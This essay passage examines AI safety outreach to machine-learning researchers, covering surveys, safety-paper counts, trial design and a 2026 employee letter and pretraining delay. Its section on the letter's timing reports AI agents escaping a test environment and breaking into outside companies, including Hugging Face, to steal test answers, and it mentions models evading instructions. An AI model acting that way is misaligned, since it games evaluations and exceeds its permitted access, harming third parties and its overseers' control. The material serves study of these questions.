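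| How much people had already heard about the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The stark message didn't drive newcomers away, at least not those who chose to attend an event with that title. But the audience was already sympathetic, with 93% agreeing beforehand that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers in any subject. People answered immediately after listening to Soares, who also co-wrote the study, and they may have felt some pressure to report more concern even though the poll was anonymous.

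The results for experts are weaker than they look, because only two of the ten lowered their estimates. The ten had also classed themselves as experts on the arguments about AI risk, which isn't the same as being experts in machine learning. The results from before the event are more informative. At that point, people's familiarity with the arguments was not significantly related to how high they put the risk. This differs from Field's finding among ML experts, and is another reason to doubt that familiarity alone produces concern.

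A simple model shows what organisers would need to know to choose between the two messages. Suppose a message reaches $N$ researchers. A share $p$ start safety work, and a share $r$ of those people choose problems that really matter. Another share $h$ of the original group become hostile, and each of them does $c$ times as much harm as one useful recruit does good. The net benefit, measured in useful recruits, is

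$$V = N(pr - hc)$$

In an invented example, 1,000 researchers see each message. The mild version offends nobody and recruits 40 people, 4 of whom choose important problems. The stark version recruits only 10, but 6 of them choose important problems. That is two more useful recruits, but if the stark version also makes 50 researchers hostile, it is better only when one useful recruit outweighs the harm done by 25 hostile researchers.

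Nobody has measured these quantities, and $r$ depends on who decides which problems matter. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Yudkowsky considered a narrower range of work useful than he did. Both participants in the 2014 conversation were keen on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software meets a specification. They mentioned tools for interpreting models only briefly, but interpretability has since become one of the main branches of safety research. If organisers misjudge relevance this easily, some work they would count as wasted may turn out to be what the field needed.

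### When sceptics reject the content

Much of this debate assumes that the arguments for concern are right and that organisers only need to find the best way to present them. One reader of the pilot called this a "risky presupposition". Many participants seemed to know the basic ideas already and to reject them for reasons the study didn't fully explore. The reader thought the safety community gave knowledgeable researchers too little credit for disagreeing.

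The largest recent survey supports the view that most researchers have different priorities from AI safety organisations. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 authors of AI papers. Asked what worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment or control. More named malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Hype was the main worry for 5%, so some researchers may see a dramatic warning about superintelligence as more hype.

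Each person was asked for only one worry, so the other 97% may still take existential risk seriously. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers directly for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A person can put a 5% chance on catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation this year. O'Donovan and colleagues object to that kind of question because it treats researchers as forecasters and leaves little room for other ideas of risk. But their own survey had a low response rate. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people invited.

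Scientists have often blamed public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, an explanation that social research has found to be flawed. Outreach organisations risk making the same mistake about scientists. One of Field's respondents objected to a reading because it extrapolated from a trend, and another because it offered drama without evidence. Many of the people Gates interviewed expected ordinary engineering to solve the problem. A friendlier introduction wouldn't answer these objections. The organisations should give sceptics better evidence if the sceptics are mistaken, and change their own minds if the sceptics are right.

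The organisers' best response is that many researchers haven't considered the question long enough to have a settled view. Muehlhauser described AI researchers who said that human-level AI was 300 years away but had never thought about points such as how quickly the number of people working on it was growing, as they often agreed when he raised them. Steinhardt, however, thought working researchers could reasonably trust their own sense of how fast the field was moving. Both may have been right about different people, so it makes sense to find out why someone disagrees before deciding what to send them.

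### How outreach can create hostility

In 2016, when Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a priority, its leader Holden Karnofsky warned that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he worried that publicity about the risks would encourage exaggerated media coverage, and believed that to some extent it already had. Such coverage could lead governments to regulate too early or in the wrong way. Researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of AI risk.

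Promoting particular research topics without support from leading ML researchers could also backfire. If those topics looked naive, people might take all risk-focused research less seriously. Karnofsky therefore wanted technical experts to help choose grants, and to keep talking about AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

To test these ideas, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI and ML researchers outside its circle and made a particular effort to find critics. It had spoken to 25 by the time Karnofsky wrote, about three-quarters of them senior. Most seemed broadly supportive, though few had spent much time on the subject, and only a couple were highly sceptical. But a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical had declined to talk. If two of the 25 were highly sceptical, the share was 8%, but it would rise to 34% (12 of 35) if all ten of the others were too. Academics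 also have good reason to be polite to a foundation that plans to fund their field.

Part of Karnofsky's warning seems less worrying now. He assumed that many researchers would resent regulation, but O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, which found that experts and the public both wanted more regulation. In Field's sample, only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. However, researchers hostile to AI safety may have been less likely to answer a survey about it, and neither study followed people over time to see whether outreach had put them off.

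Even a few hostile researchers could matter if they are senior, because they influence reviews, students and funding. Hobbhahn thought it was worth explaining safety to academics who would never work on it, because they would then be less likely to dismiss a colleague's paper as science fiction.

### Dilution and safetywashing

A mild message risks attracting researchers who call their work safety research but change very little about it. Hobbhahn found that academics were often more interested in describing their existing topic as safety than in making substantial changes, and admitted having done the same himself. This is understandable when a doctoral student needs publications and the word "safety" brings money or prestige. But the more work the label covers, the less it helps funders and students find research on the risks that motivated the outreach.

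*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting improvements in AI capabilities as progress on safety. The team, based mainly at the Center for AI Safety, tested whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable in general.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce these to one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If the correlation is high, someone could predict a model's safety ranking fairly well without knowing anything about its developers' safety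 work.

MT-Bench, which scores answers to a set of conversational questions, had a 78.7% correlation with overall capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a 62.1% correlation. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two measures of alignment with human preferences tracked overall capability about as closely as one capability test typically tracks another. Both also correlated strongly with the amount of computing used to train a model. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks.

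The findings show that a company could train a larger model and advertise the higher score as a safety achievement. The work behind a benchmark may still be useful, because a particular method might make a model safer than others of equal ability. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, either. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mostly measure whether people like a model's answers, which has little to do with whether the model would deceive its developers. Ren and colleagues justify treating them as safety tests on the grounds that laboratories still promote this kind of alignment as safety research.

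The study is only indirect evidence about outreach, because it measured benchmarks and models and didn't examine whether a friendly introduction to AI safety had led anyone to start the work. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities.

### Whether recent progress has changed the message

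Most of the evidence about messages is old for such a fast-moving field. Gates and Burns ran their pilot in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026 but collected their answers in June and July 2024. Since then, AI systems have made new contributions to theoretical physics and reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kestin and Soares note that the Olympiad result came more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted.

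Progress like this should make some objections much less common. In Field's survey, which defined artificial general intelligence as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, 42% agreed that it was too far away to worry about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. A speaker in 2026 can probably spend less time on whether powerful AI is possible and more on whether people can control it. As early as 2022, Hobbhahn found that better models made the dangers easier to imagine.

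Improvements in AI don't remove every objection, though. Someone who believes people will always be able to switch a system off may be impressed by an AI's mathematical proof and still see no danger. Others may accept that AI is becoming very powerful but worry mainly about unemployment or surveillance.

The mild message has gained official support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the 2025 list of priorities and again keeps to points of broad agreement. Its steering committee includes Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who have all warned publicly about outcomes much worse than ordinary software failure. Evidently they can support a cautious technical document and still give stark warnings elsewhere.

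The choice between the two may also be less sharp than it was. In 2022, researchers asked for empirical evidence about dangers that were still mostly hypothetical. FAR.AI's lie-detector experiments now provide some. The paper reporting them is technical enough for an ML conference and directly addresses the fear that a system could deceive its supervisors. It would be a good candidate for a new version of the pilot, with author names removed, the reading order randomised, and a follow-up a year later to see what participants were working on.

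## Whether outreach changes what researchers study

Calls and workshops can please the people who take part without changing the field. Since 2016, opinion among ML researchers has shifted towards safety, and so have the papers they publish and the jobs they take. These shifts are what we would expect if outreach works on a large scale. But AI changed so much in those years that many researchers might have turned to safety without any outreach.

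### Researchers' priorities since 2016

Between 2016 and 2019, the share of surveyed ML researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 47% to 68%, but Zhang and colleagues had broadened the definition of safety for the second survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, offer a better comparison, because they kept the original definition and asked nearly the same question in 2022 and 2023. They report 49% for 2016, 68% for 2022 and 70% for 2023. (Zhang and colleagues also give 49% for 2016 in a later summary of their work.)

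A change in the question's wording therefore does not fully explain the rise since 2016. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but a 19-point difference is too large to be explained by sampling error (95% confidence interval about 10 to 28 points). In 2023, half the respondents saw an extra example of safety research, about bias in AI, which made no difference to their answers.

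Nearly all of the increase had happened by the 2022 survey, which closed in early August, almost four months before ChatGPT came out. The 2023 survey took place in October, after ChatGPT, the letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. The two-point change between the surveys could easily be chance, and the average probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. There is therefore little reason to think that the letter or the statement changed opinion. Outreach before 2022 could have done so, but so could six years of rapid progress in AI.

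Each survey also sampled people who had recently published, so the later samples included many who were still students in 2016. Opinion in the field can change because newcomers hold different views, even if nobody changes their mind.

Researchers can also sincerely want society to do more safety research without wanting to do it themselves. The survey described Russell's version of the alignment problem, that an advanced AI system gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

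The series stops in 2023. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, describes the results as still to come. Newer surveys can help a funder choose between projects, but they can't extend the trend because they cover different questions. Field studied why experts disagree about catastrophe. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated 105 areas of safety research for importance and tractability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts which risks should come first.

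Even the same wording can get very different results from different respondents. In Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience, 93% agreed with the statement on extinction risk. Earlier, 70% of American voters had agreed with it in a 2023 poll, as had about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

### Safety's share of published papers

Papers are better evidence of a change in behaviour, because each one takes months of work. The latest count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post supported by a BlueDot grant. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. It counted papers as safety research if they dealt with frontier systems and misalignment, and put papers on truthfulness, general reliability or fairness in other categories. By this definition, there were 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in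 2026, with that year's NeurIPS still to come.

*Whose Safety?* covers ten conferences, including those on language processing and AI ethics. Its definition is also narrow, excluding papers that mention safety only in passing. The two counts give almost the same curve.

| Year | Researchers who want more priority for safety | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of papers, three conferences | Share of papers, ten conferences |
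|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 68% (broader definition) | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | – | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | – | 31 | 0.7% | – |
| 2022 | 68% | 48 | 1.0% | – |
| 2023 | 70% | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | – | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | – | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 | – | 999 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | – |

Researchers' opinions and publications changed at different times. By 2022, two-thirds of researchers wanted safety to have more priority, but it made up only 1% of papers. That share then rose eightfold in four years, starting when opinion was barely changing. So researchers had probably stayed away because they lacked suitable models to study, problems that reviewers would recognise, or money, rather than because they lacked sympathy. Changes in opinion may also have taken time to affect publications, since a student who became worried in 2019 might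 not have been free to choose a topic until several years later.

These figures depend heavily on how safety is defined. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 15% of respondents described their knowledge of AI safety as "very familiar (worked on the topic)". In the same year, safety made up 0.3% of papers by the narrow count. The fact that people don't publish every year on every topic they work on can hardly explain a fiftyfold gap. Most of the 15% were presumably thinking of robustness and reliability, which the survey's definition included.

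*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which examined 102,329 conference papers, also put robustness and explainability under safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition that tries to include everything commonly linked to the subject, such as data poisoning and gender bias. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The annual number grew by 312%, but safety was still about 2% of all AI research, the same share that ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* had found for 2017 to 2022. ETO's estimates are compatible with the conference counts because they cover a much larger literature and stop just before the sharp rise of 2024.

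Shares are more informative than raw numbers, because computer science as a whole has grown so quickly. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers comes from there being more authors, with little change in how much each one writes. This also makes it hard to tell whether anyone has switched topics. The three conferences accepted 4,998 papers in 2022, 48 of them on safety, and 12,249 in 2025, 744 of them on safety. Suppose that everyone who published in 2022 went on producing exactly the same mix of papers. The additional papers could account for the whole rise if the share of them on safety was

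$$\frac{744-48}{12{,}249-4{,}998} \approx 9.6\%$$

The same growth could therefore have occurred even if no established researcher had changed direction. Some certainly did, but the two conference counts classify papers and do not track authors from year to year. Tracking authors would show whether outreach should focus on professors or on people choosing their first topic.

A classifier applied to abstracts can also count a change of vocabulary as a change of subject. *Whose Safety?* found that 37% of safety abstracts did not describe any harm. Many of those papers probably concern techniques, such as interpretability, that interest people for reasons other than safety.

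### The number of full-time researchers

80,000 Hours puts the field at a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, including people who are not researchers. Adding up the staff of known safety organisations gives roughly 300 technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, with another 500 people in 2025 working on policy and other non-technical matters. The staff totals leave out professors who study safety but don't belong to a safety organisation, and they depend on guesses about how many people at large institutes work on safety.

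Company staff are particularly hard to count because someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests could be either a safety researcher or a product engineer. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people.

If these figures are roughly right, the number of technical researchers at safety organisations doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers at the three main conferences rose more than fifteenfold. Those researchers may have started sending more of their work to conferences, but most of the new papers must have come from people outside safety organisations.

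### Other causes of the growth

ChatGPT is an obvious alternative explanation for the growth in safety research. It made the subject famous and gave researchers a system they could try to break. Within months, people were publishing prompts that made chatbots ignore their safeguards, so there were visible failures to explain and fix. Companies needed people who could make their products behave as intended, and funders had more reason to pay for safety research. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the number of English-language articles on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, and some of this work would have been about safety even without outreach. *AI Safety for Everyone* also assumes that the spread of deep learning accounts for part of the growth in safety papers since 2016.

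The biggest proportional jump in the conference counts came between 2023 and 2024. Researchers wrote most of the 2024 papers between mid-2023 and spring 2024, soon after both ChatGPT's release and the public letters, so the effects of the two can't be separated by date.

The 2022 conference counts limit how much earlier outreach could have achieved directly. Even if outreach led to every safety paper at the three conferences that year, there were only 48, seven years after the Puerto Rico meeting. Including workshop papers and forum posts, or using a broader definition of a safety paper, would raise the number. Early outreach may also have had a delayed effect, by preparing problems and methods that other researchers took up once they had language models to study. But it had not led a large part of the field to study safety by the time ChatGPT appeared.

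Research on AI ethics provides a rough comparison group. It deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which chatbots also gave people many new reasons to study. If safety research had grown only because of general alarm about AI, ethics research should have grown in a similar way. *Whose Safety?* found that ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% and overtook it. Something favoured safety in particular, possibly outreach, but possibly also company salaries or the commercial value of models that follow instructions. Ethics was also already an established subject in 2020, so it had less room to grow.

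The topics suggest that language models and commercial demand account for much of the safety research. Across the ten conferences, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training dominate the safety papers, and any company that sells a chatbot has reason to want the last two. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) were about controlling untrusted AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, which are much closer to the fears safety organisations describe. If these organisations' arguments had been the main cause, one would expect more papers on those subjects. However, organisers often advised researchers to start with topics close to their existing work, so successful outreach could have produced a similar mix.

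*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also searched the full texts of safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders that includes frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It found such a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 available from 2026. The number without a detected link therefore rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the increase in safety papers. The search misses an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would make little difference.

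This is strong evidence that safety research has spread well beyond the organisations that promoted it, but much weaker evidence about why. Outreach is meant to influence people who don't work for safety organisations, so the 804 would include a professor persuaded by a workshop, but also one who started studying chatbots because they were new and easy to break. Direct links to safety organisations and their funders are easier to interpret. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years, and MATS was the leading organisation on 48. Some of those researchers would have done similar work without the help, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on what the grants and fellowships produced directly.

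Growth by country is weak evidence that outreach was not the main cause of the increase in safety research. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics for 2019 to 2024, shows that safety articles rose by 66% in the United States and 119% in the United Kingdom, where many of the best-known safety organisations are based, but by 365% in China and 1,481% in India. The comparison is limited because ETO's broad definition includes a lot of work that these organisations never promoted, and because the United States started from a much higher level.

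People in the field give outreach and field-building more credit. In Coefficient Giving's survey, over 60% of respondents named a specific project as one of the most important influences on their path. 80,000 Hours accepts that language models caused some of the growth but doesn't think the field would have grown nearly as much without field-building. This is plausible, because interest alone doesn't provide a mentor or a salary. But someone who names a course as a major influence may have taken it because of ChatGPT. A survey could better estimate the course's counterfactual effect by asking what they would have done if it had been full, although few people can answer that reliably.

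### Comparing people who did and did not take part

An organiser could use publication records, rather than attendees' memories, to compare what everyone at a workshop published in the two years before it and the two years after. That comparison alone would make almost any workshop look successful, because safety's share of papers at the three conferences roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. A group that attended in December 2023 and wrote four times as many safety papers two years later would only have kept pace with everyone else.

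Comparing attendees with ordinary authors would control for the growth of the field but not for the attendees' existing interest in safety, because many of them would have written more safety papers in the next two years even if the organisers had cancelled the event.

Rejected applicants are a better comparison group, because they were interested enough to apply. The best comparison is between people just above and just below the line for acceptance, who should be similar apart from the decision. The same method works for grants, but a funder would need many near misses to learn much from it. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, for example, had 37 grants. If 20% of unsuccessful applicants to a round of that size later published on safety, the funder would have an 80% chance of detecting the grants' effect only if the grants raised the share among recipients to about 50%, even with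 37 close rejections for comparison. Rejected applicants may also find money elsewhere, which would make the grants look less useful than they were. And because a grant pays for research directly, a positive result would show that money changes what people study, not that anyone had persuaded them.

### How large a trial would have to be

Choosing people at random would remove the problem of prior interest. One-to-one calls are a good subject for a trial, since the evidence for them so far is mostly self-reported. The following example uses Arkose's 2.3% response rate to cold emails and assumes that every response leads to a call; the other figures are invented. Suppose that 5% of authors would write a safety paper in the next few years anyway, and that a call raises this to 20%.

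The organiser could randomly choose half of a list of authors and email them an invitation. The fair comparison is between everyone who got an email and everyone who didn't, including all the people who ignored it. Looking only at those who took a call would bring back the original problem, because they chose to reply. But only 2.3% of the emailed group would have a call, so the average effect on that group would be tiny:

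$$0.023 \times (20-5) \approx 0.35 \text{ percentage points}$$

The trial would have to distinguish 5% from 5.35%. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of authors who write a safety paper without and with the invitation. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size (80% power). With $p_1 = 0.05$ and $p_2 = 0.0535$, each group needs about 63,000 authors.

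That is 126,000 people, more than the roughly 100,000 whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited to their survey. Inviting half of the 126,000 at Arkose's fastest rate of 500 emails a week would take almost two and a half years and lead to about 1,450 calls, well over four times as many as Arkose ever held.

The organiser could instead email everyone, wait for people to accept a call, and then decide at random which of them get one. Everyone in the first group then has a call and nobody in the second does, so the trial has to distinguish 5% from 20%. The same formula gives about 73 people per group. The first design needs several hundred times as many because the required sample depends on the square of the difference, which that design shrinks to about a fortieth of its size.

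Arkose held 311 calls, so it had enough willing people for a trial of the second kind. Turning away half the people who have accepted an invitation is awkward, particularly if they are senior. The organiser could say in the invitation that places are limited and offer the others a call later. But a research project can take more than a year to reach publication, and once the second group has had its calls, there is no untreated group left for comparison. The trial will also underestimate the effect if people who had a call pass the ideas on to colleagues in the other group. Assigning whole research groups together would help, but would require a larger sample.

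The result would apply only to ML researchers willing to take a call, but they are the right people to study if an organisation is deciding whether to hold more calls.

A 15-point effect from one conversation is also very optimistic. If a call raised the share from 5% to only 10%, each group would need about 430 people, so the trial would need nearly three times as many people as Arkose ever called. A trial that split Arkose's 311 people evenly would probably have detected a rise to 14% but could easily have missed a smaller one. Several organisations could pool their results, or the organisers of a workshop with more good applicants than places could draw lots among those they rate about equally. A lottery would fill the same number of seats, and the organisers could look up the papers of everyone in the draw a few years later.

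## How outreach may change the way AI is developed

Safety organisations hoped that the researchers they persuaded would set up safety teams, put pressure on their employers and support limits on development, as well as publish safety papers, which may not change how companies build AI systems. Outreach could also encourage AI development. Someone who hears that AI may become the most powerful technology in history might decide to fund or build it, and a safety technique might make AI more profitable.

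### Employees who asked for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. They argued that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once.

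The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to hold every company to the same rules.

That day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Mowshowitz quotes a slightly later count, which used staff totals from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is especially rough because some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind. The list also includes recruiters and salespeople,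 so it is not a count of ML researchers. But many of the most senior researchers signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter about AI risk, six of them anonymously. According to The Hill, they wanted companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to prevent criticism. Like the Google employees who refused to work on Project Maven in 2018, they were pressing their employers for concessions. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so a signature from someone at either company put little pressure on management.

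The mild wording helped to get the signatures. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticised the March 2023 call for a pause as lacking technical detail. Two months later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which did not mention a pause (Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) compares the two). Mowshowitz thinks the 2026 organisers went about as far as they could without losing signatories. Soares, of MIRI, thought they had played down the danger. He objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which readers could take to mean today's security problems even if a signatory took it to mean the end of humanity.

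### Why they signed when they did

The months before the letter gave employees plenty of new reasons to worry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several:

- On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.
- On 4 June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause development.
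- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nolan reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure.

Many of the signatories' public comments are about the speed of progress and competition between companies. Two signatories had seen in their own work that AI was improving quickly, and didn't need a safety organisation to tell them. Matthew Rahtz of Google had evaluated AI capabilities for three years and still found the recent pace shocking. Alex Cloud of Anthropic said that in a year the job had changed from writing code with Claude's help to giving Claude instructions and writing no code.

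The letter has some direct links to outreach. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative. Earlier that month the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, in an essay first reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). Several people who had spent years explaining AI risk to others also signed the letter. Bowman, Schulman and Carlsmith each produced one of the eight introductions in the 2022 pilot study, and Krakovna organised dinners for researchers in 2015. Bowman and Carlsmith now work at Anthropic, Schulman at Thinking Machines and Krakovna at Google.

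These signatories did the outreach themselves, so their signatures aren't evidence that it persuaded anyone else, though they do show that people from the safety community now work at the companies. Signatures from people who train models and have no background in safety would be better evidence of persuasion. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote of being afraid of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. The organisers could learn a lot about whether years of talks and essays had mattered by asking a few hundred such people when they first became worried and what prompted it.

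The incidents explain the letter's timing better than outreach does, since people had been making the same arguments for over a decade. But a break-in alone would more naturally lead to demands for better computer security. The signatories worried that AI would start improving itself faster than people could follow, an idea that safety organisations had promoted since the 2000s and that the guests in Puerto Rico debated in 2015. Outreach probably helped employees see the incidents as signs of something worse, though an engineer who watches an AI system take over most of the coding could think of self-improvement without any outreach. David Krueger, founder of the non-profit Evitable, guessed that many signatories felt a general unease with many causes.

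### Pressure through the job market

Researchers can influence AI companies by choosing where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice there. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says that after a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

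If Amodei is right, outreach can affect companies that have no particular interest in its arguments, because every researcher who comes to care about safety makes it slightly harder for a careless company to hire. The effect should be largest where talent is scarce, as at the frontier laboratories. But Amodei is a chief executive explaining why his own company is good for the industry, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. Other companies may also have adopted some of these practices because customers or regulators wanted them.

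Several companies now have formal safety roles. The signatories include OpenAI's head of safety, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, and Meta's director of alignment and risk. Researchers who were persuaded of the risks built some of the safety teams at these companies, but a company that sells a chatbot to the public would need people to stop the chatbot giving dangerous advice even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence.

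### A six-week delay and its effect

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation, and wanted time to improve both. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

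The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep looking for better methods in November and December and use what they find when pretraining begins.

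The same essay proposed waiting periods, during which a company may not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. According to Lifland, these would have a much larger effect.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

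Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, but the estimate for it assumes the company keeps it up throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland describes the figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain. The numbers also come from a group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, though its model is detailed enough for a critic to rerun with other assumptions.

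A delay can be useful even if it barely slows AI development. Anthropic could use the six weeks, for example, to protect its next model from theft. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may well matter more than the delay.

It is hard to say how much of this resulted from outreach. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, but soon realised that it would also bring serious risks. By 2016 he was working on those risks in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and two of his co-authors had attended the Puerto Rico conference. But he doesn't credit a meeting, a book or a person with changing his mind, and he was close enough to the research that he could have seen the problem on his own.

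There is also little sign that employees forced the decision. Amodei had signed their letter and had called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, although *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that pressure on the industry had grown after several cases of models appearing to evade human instructions. Amodei's existing concern about safety, the year's worrying events and a wish to show legislators that slowing down is possible would together be enough to explain the delay.

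### DeepMind's first investor

The best-known example of outreach apparently speeding up AI is the funding of DeepMind. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010. That year, Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit, which Peter Thiel had helped to start. Thiel was DeepMind's first significant investor.

According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's annual conference and secured his backing there. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which retells a New York Times story, places the meeting at a party at Thiel's home. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and opened by remarking that the bishop and the knight are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day and later invested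 about $2.25 million.

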